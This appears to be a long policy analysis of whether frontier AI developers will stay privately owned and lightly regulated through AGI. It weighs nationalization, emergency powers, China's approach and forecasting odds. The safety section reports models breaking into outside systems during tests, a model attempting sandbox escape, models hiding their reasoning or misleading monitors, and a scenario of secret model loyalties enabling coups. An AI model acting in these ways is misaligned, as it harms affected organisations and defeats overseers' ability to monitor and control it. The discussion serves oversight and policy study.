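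Aschenbrenner argues that regulation might be adequate if AI developed slowly, but that a rapid takeoff would be more like fighting a war. No agency could write a rule in advance for his example, in which a government must decide whether to delay a training run by three months because the safety tests look ambiguous, just as it learns that China has stolen the model's weights.

But some arm's-length regulation is fast. American nuclear plants, many of them privately owned, have to notify their regulator within an hour of declaring an emergency. Stock exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent, as happened four times in March 2020. Nobody has to hold a hearing, because the regulator approved the rule beforehand and every trader can read it.

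A rule like that needs an agreed measure, such as a share index, and nobody has one for an AI that is slipping out of its developer's control. Until someone finds one, an official who wants to act within hours will have to use judgment. The June export order took effect within hours, but it rested on no published standard. That ordinary regulation is slow is therefore a reason to expect officials to use more discretion, but much less clearly a reason to expect public ownership.

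### Could emergency powers be enough?

Governments can act quickly in a crisis without taking over the companies involved. The best example is Covid, which Aschenbrenner cites for the opposite purpose. He's right that it shows how suddenly Washington can mobilize, but the government didn't take over the vaccine makers. In July 2020 it agreed to pay Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if the vaccine worked. That December, the FDA reviewed the evidence and authorized the vaccine under an emergency power that Congress had created years earlier.

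Banking law goes further, letting the government take complete control of a private company for a short time under a statute that bankers know about in advance. On Friday, March 10, 2023, California's regulator closed Silicon Valley Bank and put the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation in charge. Customers could reach their money on Monday, and another private bank bought most of the business before the end of the month. Congress could write a similar law for AI, letting officials run a developer's most dangerous systems for a limited time and requiring a judge to review the decision within days.

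Such a power would count against the ownership claim while officials were using it, but it could leave the arrangement intact before and after. It would work much less well if the emergency never ended. A bank's emergency ends when a healthier bank buys it, but an AGI would be just as powerful after 90 days as on the first day. Officials would probably renew their control several times, and at some point it would no longer be temporary.

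The events of 2026 suggest that temporary measures tend to come back. When OpenAI limited its launch of GPT-5.6, it said it didn't believe this kind of government access process should become the long-term default, according to the intelligence firm RANE. By October, officials were reviewing the top models of three companies.

### China's private developers

China's government could take over an AI company far more easily than Washington could, but it mostly hasn't. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are private, and Alibaba's shares trade in New York and Hong Kong. A 2025 law reaffirmed that private companies are an important part of the economy. The state still directs all of these companies closely.

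Some of this direction follows written rules. A company that offers the public a chatbot able to influence opinion must pass a security assessment and register its model with the internet regulator. Much of the rest is informal or depends on tiny shareholdings. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, is one of China's largest AI developers. In 2021 a state-backed investor took 1 percent of its main Chinese subsidiary, along with the right to name one of the subsidiary's three directors. In November 2020 regulators halted the financial company Ant Group's share sale, two days before trading was due to begin and soon after its founder, Jack Ma, had criticized them in a speech. Ant remained privately owned, but Ma later gave up control of it.

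The Cairo Review calls China's approach a "strategic exoskeleton" around the industry. State-owned companies build computing centers that developers can rent, ministries set standards and buy AI services, and officials pull companies into national projects without taking them over. Beijing might go further if a developer became indispensable and resisted instructions, if war broke out over Taiwan, or if American labs crossed a dangerous threshold first. Even then, according to the article, it would turn to tighter licensing, compulsory access to models and control over chips before any expropriation.

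On the four tests from the opening section, a Chinese developer would mostly pass on ownership and do badly on the rest. Officials can change their demands without publishing a rule. They strongly influence which models reach the public, and a company would take a serious risk by challenging them in court over it. Even the pass on ownership is doubtful where the state holds a 1 percent stake that comes with a board seat.

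American AI companies are in one respect closer to the state than Chinese labs are. The Cairo Review finds no evidence that Chinese labs are deeply involved in their country's military industry, whereas the Pentagon uses American models and Anthropic has had engineers inside the NSA. The article also argues that the two governments are likely to make opposite mistakes. Beijing may gradually stifle its developers, while Washington may leave its own alone for too long and then intervene in a rush, with doubtful legal authority.

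China's example doesn't prove that an American government would direct AI companies without taking ownership. The Communist Party can wait because hardly anyone in China can refuse it for long, whereas an American president who has just lost in court might decide that only ownership would give him lasting control. But he would need Congress to approve a takeover, and a Congress willing to do that would presumably also grant the licensing and inspection powers that would make a takeover unnecessary.

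### Ownership is the safer half

The objection weakens the forecast's claim about regulation much more than its claim about ownership. A government that believed in AGI would want to know what the models could do, keep them from foreign spies, use the best ones itself and decide who else could have them. It could do all this while the shareholders kept their shares. Even Aschenbrenner's own project, modeled on Boeing, might let every investor keep their stake.

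The ownership claim could also fail, because the forecast requires that companies keep their own managers. If officials pressed Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind into a joint venture and chose its director, shareholders would keep a stake, but the arrangement would fail the first test in substance. Outright public ownership seems most likely after a disaster that voters blame on a developer, or after a bankruptcy. Schneier and Sanders believe that OpenAI and Anthropic are unsustainable as private firms, though they don't claim to know when the money will run out. The Cairo Review mentions a draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn that refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence.

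Arm's-length regulation could last through AGI only if Congress passed a law before officials became frightened. The law would need to give officials powers that take effect within hours, set a public standard for using those powers, and allow a court to end an emergency. Without it, officials who suddenly believed that a company had AGI would probably do what they did in June 2026, when they sent one company a letter and another a request.

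## Safety under private development and under state control

Whether a government takeover would be safer is a separate question from whether it is likely. This section compares today's developers, working under light rules, with a single project in which the US government merges the leading developers and directs their work.

Who runs AGI development affects how hard developers race, how well they protect model weights and how carefully they work on safety. It also affects who can check that work, whether anyone can halt development, and how concentrated power becomes. The companies' record in 2026 provides evidence on most of these points. No state AGI project exists, so the evidence about state control comes mainly from older secret programs, especially nuclear weapons production.

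### What went wrong at the companies

The attack on Hugging Face was the worst of several incidents in which a developer's models got into an outside organization's systems without permission. The table lists others, mostly from ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026).

| Developer | Whose systems its models entered | How the public found out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | An Australian government site for health statistics, in June | Australia's prime minister announced it in September |
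| Anthropic | Three organizations, during tests | Anthropic disclosed it in late July |
| Meta | One company, during a test | Meta disclosed it in early August |
| Google | Three companies, during tests in May | Google confirmed it after The Wall Street Journal asked |

The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the breach. Anthropic's record looks better. It reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three break-ins, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报. Two of the affected companies had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them.

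One argument for having several competing developers is that they will make different mistakes, but competition has given the industry less variety than it seemed to have. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta reportedly used the same testing vendor, a start-up called Irregular, which was also running Google's tests (Ofonagoro, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor*).

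The public incidents are a small part of the total. Mills (2026), in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases of problematic behavior. That count includes failed attempts and tests designed to provoke misbehavior, so it is less alarming than it sounds. For example, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 model tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5 percent of runs of a test it couldn't complete any other way. At that rate, 100,000 runs would produce 1,500 attempts. Most of the cases aren't known to have caused real-world harm, but outsiders can't pick out the serious ones because many are still secret.

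A government laboratory might not have done much better. In July, models took unauthorized actions against real people during tests run by Britain's AI Security Institute, a state body.

### Pausing alone

A company can stop its own training whenever it likes but can't stop anyone else's. Every week of delay helps its competitors, so it is tempted to stop too late and resume too soon.

OpenAI nevertheless slowed down twice. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company paused some frontier training in August and moved resources to safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons: the Hugging Face attack, and early evidence that Astra, a model it was about to finish, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework.

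The second pause began on September 20, after a research model got limited access to the internet, and lasted until October 1. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and decided to abandon the affected training run. Around the same time, it delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised safety concerns.

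OpenAI's pause is good evidence that a private developer will sometimes restrain itself at a real cost. But the pause lasted only 11 days, ChatGPT kept running, and no outside body had to agree that it was safe to resume. OpenAI told the public about the pause on September 25, five days after it began. Anthropic responded to its own incidents by moving about 150 engineers to security and reliability and pausing nonessential training, though its essential training presumably continued.

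Stopping seems technically easy. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, says a central system can now cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Deciding to give the order while competitors keep working is the difficult part.

OpenAI has since proposed that developers show their safeguards work before they push AI past agreed thresholds, beginning with how well people can monitor a model (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). The company argues that a lab that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors. The proposal suggests that OpenAI doesn't expect voluntary pauses to be enough as models improve. It does not specify the first threshold, and so far nobody has to follow it.

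### What outsiders know about internal models

Private developers face more outside scrutiny than a classified project would. Their employees can resign and talk to reporters, competitors look for flaws in their models, and prosecutors can demand documents. But the developers still decide which outsiders get inside access, and a dispute at OpenAI in October showed that this access can easily be lost.

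OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face attack. On October 9 it confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides. OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that he had been told he was fired for how he communicated with it. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI models monitorable, and the researchers' letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything.

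The public evidence doesn't show who was right. OpenAI has legitimate secrets to protect, and it hasn't said exactly what the three researchers did wrong. But even if it had good reasons to dismiss them, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an outside evaluator. The researchers said they feared that the way OpenAI handled their dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement about safety.

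Outsiders know least about the most powerful models. According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, the employees who think these models can't be released safely disagree about what to do. Some think the problem is fixable, and others want to stop training new models. A third proposal is to keep future frontier models inside the companies. Mills's sources say the most advanced models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or given their human monitors a false account of it.

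These sources are anonymous, but neither company disputed the basic problem in its published reply. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security.

Anthropic is right about this, and it matters for regulation. The incidents of 2026 happened mostly during testing, before public release. If developers stop releasing their best models, a rule that takes effect at release will not apply to them. The audits promised in the White House accord are supposed to cover controls on training and internal use, but they have not yet produced results.

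### The case for one government project

The main safety argument for centralization is that a single project could stop without losing to a less careful American company. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points out that Anthropic's safety policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was overtaking it. A government project could set one list of danger thresholds, and domestic competition, at least, would give it no reason to abandon them.

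Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should set up such a project, but describes conditions that would make one safer:

- Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run immediately. A longer halt would need approval from increasingly senior people.
- Congress would create a board of technical experts with the legal power to block the project's next step.
- The board would vote before each major stage, including the start of training and the first internal use of a model, and a supermajority would have to approve.
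- A separate team would estimate the risk of catastrophe at each stage.

Before each vote, the technical staff would have to present a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the next step is safe enough. The US nuclear regulator, for example, expects a reactor's design to show that a large core meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years. Nobody knows how to calculate a comparable number for AGI. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore expects that a project that took the requirement seriously would have to pause, perhaps for a long time. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* agrees that full safety cases are still an aspiration, though it wants structured safety documents to be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error from rewards.)

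Most of the benefit comes from these conditions rather than from public ownership. Congress could impose nearly all of them on private companies, including the board and the right of junior staff to stop a run. If the government took over without these conditions, the developer would have no domestic competitor and no independent check.

### The record of secret state programs

A government that both runs a dangerous facility and judges its safety has a conflict of interest, and secrecy keeps out people who might correct its mistakes. The United States allows a fairly direct comparison of state-run and privately owned nuclear facilities, because the same government made plutonium for bombs and regulated private power plants.

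In December 1949, operators at the Hanford plutonium plant in Washington State deliberately released about 8,000 curies of radioactive iodine in an experiment meant to help detect Soviet plutonium production. People living downwind did not learn of it until 1986. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the most serious at an American commercial reactor, released fewer than 30 curies of radioactive iodine, and the public heard about it the same morning.

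The comparison is imperfect because Hanford was built in a wartime rush and safety standards in 1949 were lower everywhere. But secrecy also kept residents, doctors and courts from pushing those standards up. Four decades later, the weapons plants still had serious problems. In 1989 the FBI raided Rocky Flats, a plant in Colorado owned by the Energy Department that made plutonium parts for bombs. Rockwell, the contractor running the plant, later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes and paid $18.5 million.

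Less open governments have done worse. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992.

State programs can improve, though sometimes only partly. In 1988 Congress created an independent board to oversee safety at the nuclear weapons plants. The Energy Department has to give the board access and answer its recommendations, but it doesn't have to accept them. For this reason, Hastings-Woodhouse wants an AGI board's decisions to be binding.

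Internal dissent has been weak too. Four physicists advised the government committee that considered how to use the atomic bomb, but their advice wasn't binding. Other Manhattan Project scientists wrote a report and a petition against dropping the bomb on Japan without warning, but neither changed anything. Several agencies now have formal channels for dissent, but fear of retaliation often keeps employees from using them, and agencies have occasionally broken their own rules by retaliating. OpenAI's three researchers lost their jobs but could still publish a letter, whereas an employee of a classified project could go to prison for making secret details public.

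Governments are better than private developers at getting urgent warnings to senior leaders. In 1959 the United States set up a system for sending critical intelligence to the president and other senior officials, and in its first year the system cut the average delay from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. A state AGI project could use a similar system to report a dangerous model, and so could a private developer if the law required it.

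### Keeping the weights from thieves

A thief who copies a model's weights can remove its safeguards. The developer could also suddenly lose its lead, and with it any time it hoped to spend on safety.

Hastings-Woodhouse cites a finding by the RAND Corporation, a research organization, that companies may be unable to stop a determined foreign state from stealing their model weights without government help. A single project would have that help and fewer systems to defend. But Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note from a nonprofit that studies the transition to advanced AI, raises two objections to this argument. A single national project would be a more attractive target, and China might attack it earlier and harder. If the project grew very large, it could also have more buildings and employees to protect than several smaller companies combined.

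State ownership has not always kept dangerous technology secure. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall passed secrets from the Manhattan Project to the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy of an American bomb in 1949. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the NSA. Within weeks, North Korean hackers used one of them in an attack that disrupted hospitals across Britain.

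The government knows things about foreign spies that companies don't, but it can share that knowledge with several developers, or require them to meet a strict security standard, without owning any of them. Forethought sees no reason in principle why the US government couldn't secure several projects, though it admits it isn't an expert on this. If the government can secure only one project, the case for centralization becomes much stronger.

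### One race ends and another may speed up

The leading American developer might be two months ahead of its closest domestic competitor and nine months ahead of China. Suppose it discovers that its newest model deceives its monitors and that a fix will take six months. How long it can safely pause development depends on what everyone else does.

| Situation | How long it can stop before someone catches up |
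|---|---|
| The leader stops alone | 2 months |
| American developers merge and China doesn't react | 9 months |
| They merge and China responds by gaining five months | 4 months |
| A law makes all American developers stop, and China doesn't react | 9 months |

In this example, a merger gives the leader enough time unless China reacts strongly, in which case the project falls two months short and must either leave the repair unfinished or lose its lead. The binding law gives the same nine months as a successful merger, and Beijing would probably find it less alarming than a national AGI project. The United States has no such law yet, though the SAFE AI Act would let officials limit the pace of development.

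The effect of a merger is very uncertain. Combining the companies' chips could extend the American lead and allow a longer pause, but bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could shrink the lead. China might pool its own developers' resources, or even blockade Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. Forethought's best guess is that a merger would intensify the race between the two countries. It also expects that a project set up to beat China would find it politically hard to pause when a pause was most needed.

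The Manhattan Project gives some support to this last worry. It began because scientists feared that Germany would build a bomb first. By late 1944 the Allies had strong evidence that Germany was nowhere near one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project when he learned this, but almost everyone else stayed, and the work continued after Germany surrendered.

States can also pause together, which companies in different countries would struggle to do. In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a treaty. The pause lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961. A government needs enough control over its AI companies to make them comply with an agreement like this, but it doesn't need to own them.

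### Does deregulation buy security?

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls giving up safety rules to beat China the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that the idea rests on three false assumptions.

Abiri disputes three claims about the AI race. The first is that a lead gained through speed will last. Abiri reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 percent to 2 percent in 13 months, so a country that gives up its safety rules may gain only a few months' advantage. The second is that removing rules makes innovation much faster. Abiri replies that clear rules reduce uncertainty and can attract investment. The third is that winning the race makes a country more secure. Abiri thinks it would instead spread tools for cyberattacks and biological weapons, and end with countries deploying AGI that nobody could control.

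The reply to the third assumption is the most convincing. A government gains very little security from being first to build a model it can't control, whatever its rival is doing. The evidence against the first assumption is suggestive, but it dates from 2025 and is based on the small gap in test scores between released models. The gap between unreleased models could be larger.

The reply to the second is weaker. Much of the research on regulation and innovation that Abiri draws on concerns environmental rules, which generally have small effects on competitiveness. A carmaker can meet an emissions standard and keep selling cars. But if officials make an AI developer stop training for six months, their purpose is to delay it, and the delay will put it at some disadvantage.

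Abiri's argument also applies to a state project that exists mainly to win a race. If American advantages last only months, a merger or a domestic law would add little time for safety. The United States and China would need to slow down together. In September President Trump and President Xi agreed to share information on AI dangers, which is a very modest start. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that a national laboratory develop ways to verify a future agreement, such as detecting secret training runs. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores a more ambitious idea, a joint AGI project run by several governments, but Forethought doesn't currently plan to continue that research.

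### Who ends up with the power

Forethought thinks centralization would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. A single project would have no domestic competitor with the expertise and motive to expose its misconduct. The project would have little commercial reason to sell its best models, so everyone else would have weaker ones. It would also work more closely with the president than any one of several companies could.

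At the extreme, a small group might use the project to seize power. Coups have traditionally needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, any of whom may refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this obstacle by doing much of these people's work. Someone inside the project might also give its models a secret loyalty, so that they appeared to serve the public but would obey one person at a decisive moment. If several companies had models of similar strength, they could inspect one another's models and help defend against a coup.

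A government could reduce these dangers by limiting the project to training and safety testing, letting private companies adapt and sell the models, and having Congress restrict what else the project could do. Forethought has seen no plan that looks strong enough. It worries most that a project with enormous power could ignore the checks on it.

Private development doesn't prevent concentration of power either. Forethought's argument depends on competition pushing companies to sell their best models, but by November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly had internal models far more powerful than any they had released. If they decided never to release such models, a few executives would control abilities that no customer, competitor or regulator had. A private company may also comply with an improper request from the state, as the telegraph companies did during their long cooperation with American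 intelligence.

How much these safety considerations matter depends partly on how likely AI is to escape human control. Researchers at Forethought put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent. Someone who thinks the risk is 50 percent might accept much more concentration of power in exchange for a better chance of stopping in time.

### How much depends on the government

A merger would end the race among American companies under almost any president. Its effect on security would depend mostly on the government's competence. Its effects on pausing, scrutiny and concentration of power would also depend on the government's character, because officials would decide when to pause, what to classify and whom to exclude.

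In late September, while OpenAI's training was paused, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China (Condon 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had both called for a slowdown. Trump was talking about national policy, and engineers on a government project might still have stopped a particular run. But an 11-day pause would probably have been harder to get if the White House had been directing all frontier training that month.

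Forethought points out that private development also needs a good government, because somebody has to regulate the race. If the government regulates badly, it may waste developers' time or let them race, but each company can still stop itself, as OpenAI did. If the government runs the only project, however, nobody else can stop that project when it is run badly.

Centralization still becomes more attractive if regulation can't restrain the race at all, and Forethought lists this among the main ways its best guess could be wrong.

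## How likely the forecast is

Two people who both call the forecast "likely" may disagree about most of what it contains. One may expect AGI in 2028 and judge the forecast only by who owns the company that builds it, while the other expects AGI in 2035 and also requires published rules and usable courts. To compare their views, they have to turn the forecast into a question with a numerical answer.

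### Writing the question down

The question needs a definition of AGI, a deadline for its arrival, and a choice between ownership alone and ownership with arm's-length regulation. One version covers ownership alone: if an American company builds an AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people by the end of 2029, will private shareholders still own most of the company and choose its managers a year later? A stricter version also requires the company to pass the opening section's tests of arm's-length regulation.

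The date of AGI determines how many years the company has to stay private. Someone who expects AGI in 2045 could, without contradiction, think a takeover is very likely before AGI but very unlikely by 2029.

### The arithmetic

If the government has the same chance, *p*, of taking over the leading developers each year, the chance that they are still private after *n* years is (1 − *p*)^*n*. When *p* is 10 percent, that chance is 90 percent after one year, 81 percent after two and 73 percent after three. The chance that the whole forecast comes true is this figure multiplied by the chance that regulation stays at arm's length if the companies stay private. All the inputs in this table are illustrative.

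| Chance of a takeover each year | Still private after three years | Whole forecast, if arm's-length rules have a 60% chance | Whole forecast, if they have a 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86% | 51% | 26% |
| 10% | 73% | 44% | 22% |
| 20% | 51% | 31% | 15% |
| 5%, then 15%, then 40% | 48% | 29% | 15% |

The last row, where the risk rises each year, is probably the most realistic, because officials should become more worried as AGI gets closer. The chance that the companies stay private for all three years is 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.60, or about 48 percent, close to the result for a constant annual risk of 20 percent. But more than 60 percent of the total risk falls in the third year. After two years the companies would still be private in 81 percent of cases, and an observer could easily conclude that the danger had been exaggerated.

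The two factors are also likely to be correlated. A government frightened enough to consider a takeover would be more inclined to send secret orders to the companies it left private. Someone who uses 60 percent for the calm scenario in the first row should therefore use a lower figure in the last row. Using 30 percent there would make the overall forecast 15 percent, compared with 51 percent in the first row.

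The events of 2026 matter mainly for the second factor. Anyone who expects officials to keep acting without published standards, as they did in June, should choose 30 percent or less. Someone who expects Congress to pass a licensing law with clear standards and court review can more easily defend 60 percent.

### What forecasters have published

Nobody appears to have published a probability for the whole forecast or run a large expert survey on it. *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development* describes the closest substitute, a 2025 workshop that Anderson-Samways and Delaney ran for the think tank IAPS. Metaculus, where volunteers post probabilities, and Manifold (2024), where people bet play money, host narrower questions.

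| Source | What would count as "yes" | Estimate | Date | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson-Samways and Delaney | A US government-led project builds and acquires the first AI that speeds up AI research tenfold, assuming the US gets there first by the end of 2035 | 34% | 2025 | 11 |
| Metaculus | The group that develops the first AGI is "part of a government project" | 11% | October 2026 | 97 |
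| Metaculus | That group is "part of a for-profit corporation" | 87% | October 2026 | 129 |
| Manifold | "Hard nationalization" of any frontier AI company by January 1, 2030 | 47% | September 2025 | 9 |
| Manifold | "Soft nationalization" of any frontier AI company by the same date | 79% | June 2026 | 12 |

These numbers can differ without contradicting each other, because a single future could produce a different answer to almost every question. Suppose that in 2029 an American company owned entirely by investors builds AGI under a law that requires a federal license for large training runs and places government officials inside the company with broad oversight powers. On Metaculus, the for-profit question would resolve "yes" and the government-project question probably "no". Manifold's definition of soft nationalization would be met, but not its definition of hard nationalization. The workshop's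 answer would depend on whether the government had acquired the model. The forecast would have been right about private ownership, but people would disagree about whether the regulation was arm's-length.

### Eleven people on a government project

Six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy took part in the three-hour workshop. A project counted as government-led only if the government decided when to start and stop developing the model and acquired the finished model. On average, the experts put the probability of a government-led project at 40 percent and the forecasters put it at 28 percent. The participants were very unsure, with 90 percent intervals that averaged 11 to 61 percent.

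They divided the total of 34 percent among five kinds of project:

- a consortium of several labs, 14 percent
- a single willing contractor, 9 percent
- a government lab, 4 percent
- a company nationalized partway through the work, 4 percent
- a company legally compelled to do the work, 3 percent

This breakdown gives rough limits for the forecast. A developer would clearly lose its private owners in the nationalization case, and might have lost them earlier in the government-lab case. Together, these cases account for at most 8 percent. If every consortium also ended private ownership, the total would be 22 percent, so the probability that private ownership lasts is between 78 and 96 percent. But officials would control training in all five cases, so on these figures the whole forecast can be at most 66 percent likely.

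The forecast's probability should be well below that. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes a case in which the White House gets daily reports on a training run and can force it to stop, but lets it finish. This wouldn't count as a government-led project, because the company keeps the model, but it might not count as arm's-length regulation either.

The ownership figures may also be too favorable to the forecast. The workshop's definition doesn't count government takeovers that happen after the model is finished, and two participants thought a takeover was more likely then than during training. The question above would include some of those cases because it allows an extra year.

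Historical frequencies don't narrow the range much. The organizers showed participants 35 past American innovations in five overlapping groups. The government had led 78 percent of the very expensive projects but only 23 percent of the major AI developments, and weighting the five groups equally gave an estimate of 59 percent. *Will the US Government Control the First AGI?*, a separate study of past innovations, estimated 30 to 31 percent after adjusting for high costs and geopolitical tension. A reader of that study called its data "sketchy" and objected to how it applied the idea of government control. Both estimates are sensitive to the choice of inventions, and one workshop participant noted that the organizers' list contained no nationalizations.

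### Why the betting odds are hard to use

Metaculus's estimate for a government project was 10 percent in October 2024 (*Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI*, 2021) and 11 percent two years later. It may have barely changed because forecasters concluded that neither the export order nor the Pentagon's fight with Anthropic made a government project more likely. But the number of forecasters rose only from 90 to 97, so many of the predictions could be old.

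The site's answers are also somewhat inconsistent, so differences of a few points on these questions mean very little. In December 2024 Metaculus users gave a 12 percent chance that a "nationalized organization" would develop the first AGI. That was slightly more than they had given a government project two months earlier, though a government project sounds like the broader category. On Metaculus' *What type of research group will develop the first transformative AI?* (2023), the probabilities for six kinds of group added up to 106 percent in July 2025.

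Metaculus users expect a "Manhattan/Apollo project toward AGI" to start in February 2028 and the first general AI to arrive in November 2030. A huge public effort would then have almost three years to succeed, yet they give government projects only an 11 percent chance of building it first. Different people answered the questions, which may explain some of this apparent conflict. Forecasters may also expect companies to beat the project or to do its work under contract.

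Manifold's numbers depend heavily on how nationalization is defined. In *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized*, "hard" nationalization means the federal government gets majority ownership and voting rights, or comprehensive control, for example by appointing the executives and owning all the research. "Soft" nationalization requires measures from at least two of three categories: management, operations and finance. A license requirement for large training runs counts as an operational measure, and permanent government liaisons with broad oversight authority count as a management measure. A law like the SAFE AI Act could therefore lead to a "yes" even if the government bought no shares.

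The word "any" also raises the estimate, because it covers smaller developers as well as the leaders. In September 2025, bettors put the chance of hard nationalization at 21 percent for OpenAI, 25 for Anthropic, 19 for Google DeepMind, 30 for xAI and 39 for some other developer. If these events were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 80 percent, but bettors put it at 47 percent. They may have expected the government to take over several companies together or none, which is plausible. There were also only nine bettors, and they may not have checked whether their estimates were consistent.

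For comparison with the earlier table, 47 percent over four and a quarter years is about 14 percent a year. That would leave a 64 percent chance of no hard nationalization over three years. The 47 percent estimate is higher than the workshop's numbers suggest, and it comes from very few people, none of whom had real money at stake.

Real money doesn't guarantee a better estimate. Polymarket's *Will the US federal government take a stake in OpenAI?* stood at 13 percent in May 2026, with only about $3,000 of orders available, so a small bet could move the price. In June, Prediction Hunt's *OpenAI Government Stake Hits 64% After Trump-Sanders-Altman Convergence* reported that the odds of a stake by the end of the year had jumped to 64 percent. Bettors had reacted to favorable remarks about public stakes by Trump and Sanders, without a signed agreement. No deal appears to have followed by early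 December, but that doesn't prove the price was wrong, since events with a 64 percent chance fail to happen more than a third of the time.

Even a "yes" would be weak evidence about the forecast. A similar contract, in Struct's *Will the US federal government take a stake in NVIDIA Corporation?*, counts direct equity ownership and sets no minimum size, so a tiny nonvoting stake would be enough for a "yes".

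### The state's role in AI 2027

Scenarios can describe a government's actions in much more detail than a betting question can. The 2025 scenario *AI 2027* follows a fictional leading developer called OpenBrain. After Chinese spies steal one of OpenBrain's models, the White House considers nationalizing the company, decides against it, and adds military and intelligence staff to the company's security team. Later in 2027, after a leak reveals that a newer model is misaligned, officials join OpenBrain's executives on a committee that oversees the company. The officials also consider replacing its chief executive but drop the idea when employees protest.

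OpenBrain keeps its owners throughout, but it stops being regulated at arm's length before superintelligence arrives. In one of the scenario's two endings, the president also uses the Defense Production Act to move most of the competitors' computing power to OpenBrain. The competitors' shareholders would still own their companies, but those companies could no longer build AGI.

The scenario describes one detailed path without giving its probability. Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote it with others, called themselves "highly uncertain" when they published it. Cheng and Katzke's *Soft Nationalization* doesn't attach probabilities to its scenarios either. Both works describe government control growing while ownership stays private, a combination that most of the betting questions don't cover.

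### Less time, but a sharper shock

If AGI arrives soon, the government has fewer years to take over frontier AI. In October 2026, Metaculus users' median forecast for AGI was November 2030, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036. If, for illustration, the chance of a takeover were 10 percent a year from December 2026, the probability that private ownership lasts until AGI would be 87 percent for the earliest of those dates, 66 percent for the median and 35 percent for the latest.

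Four of the workshop's participants argued that a slow-moving government might not have a project ready if the AI arrived within several years. One added that officials might not notice a system whose main achievement was faster AI research.

But the yearly chance of a takeover may be higher if progress is fast. Fast progress is more alarming, and officials who have had no time to build up inspections and licensing may see a takeover as their only way to get control. At 5 percent a year, the chance of staying private for ten years is 60 percent. For the chance to fall that low in two years, the yearly chance of a takeover would have to be about 23 percent, so fast progress would have to make a takeover more than four times as likely in any given year to offset the shorter time.

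Some forecasters expect AGI soon. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, tracks a milestone called the Automated Coder, reached when a leading developer would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published by August 2026, gives a simple way to calculate when the Automated Coder might arrive. Kokotajlo estimates that AI makes engineers twice as fast, a gain of 1 over working unaided, and that this gain doubles every five months. The Automated Coder corresponds to engineers working 20 times as fast, a gain of 19. Reaching that gain takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which points to the spring of 2028. If the gain doubles every three and a half months, it takes only 15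 months. An Automated Coder isn't AGI, though it could bring AGI closer by speeding up research.

These dates assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, without the government slowing it down. A government takeover or a strict licensing law could postpone AGI, so any estimate that combines these dates with a chance of intervention has to allow for a possible delay.

If AGI arrives early, the forecast is probably more likely to be right about private ownership but less likely to be right about regulation. Two years is little time to authorize and pay for a takeover or to set up a licensing system, so officials would be more likely to rely on letters and requests. A later date makes both a takeover and a proper system of rules more feasible.

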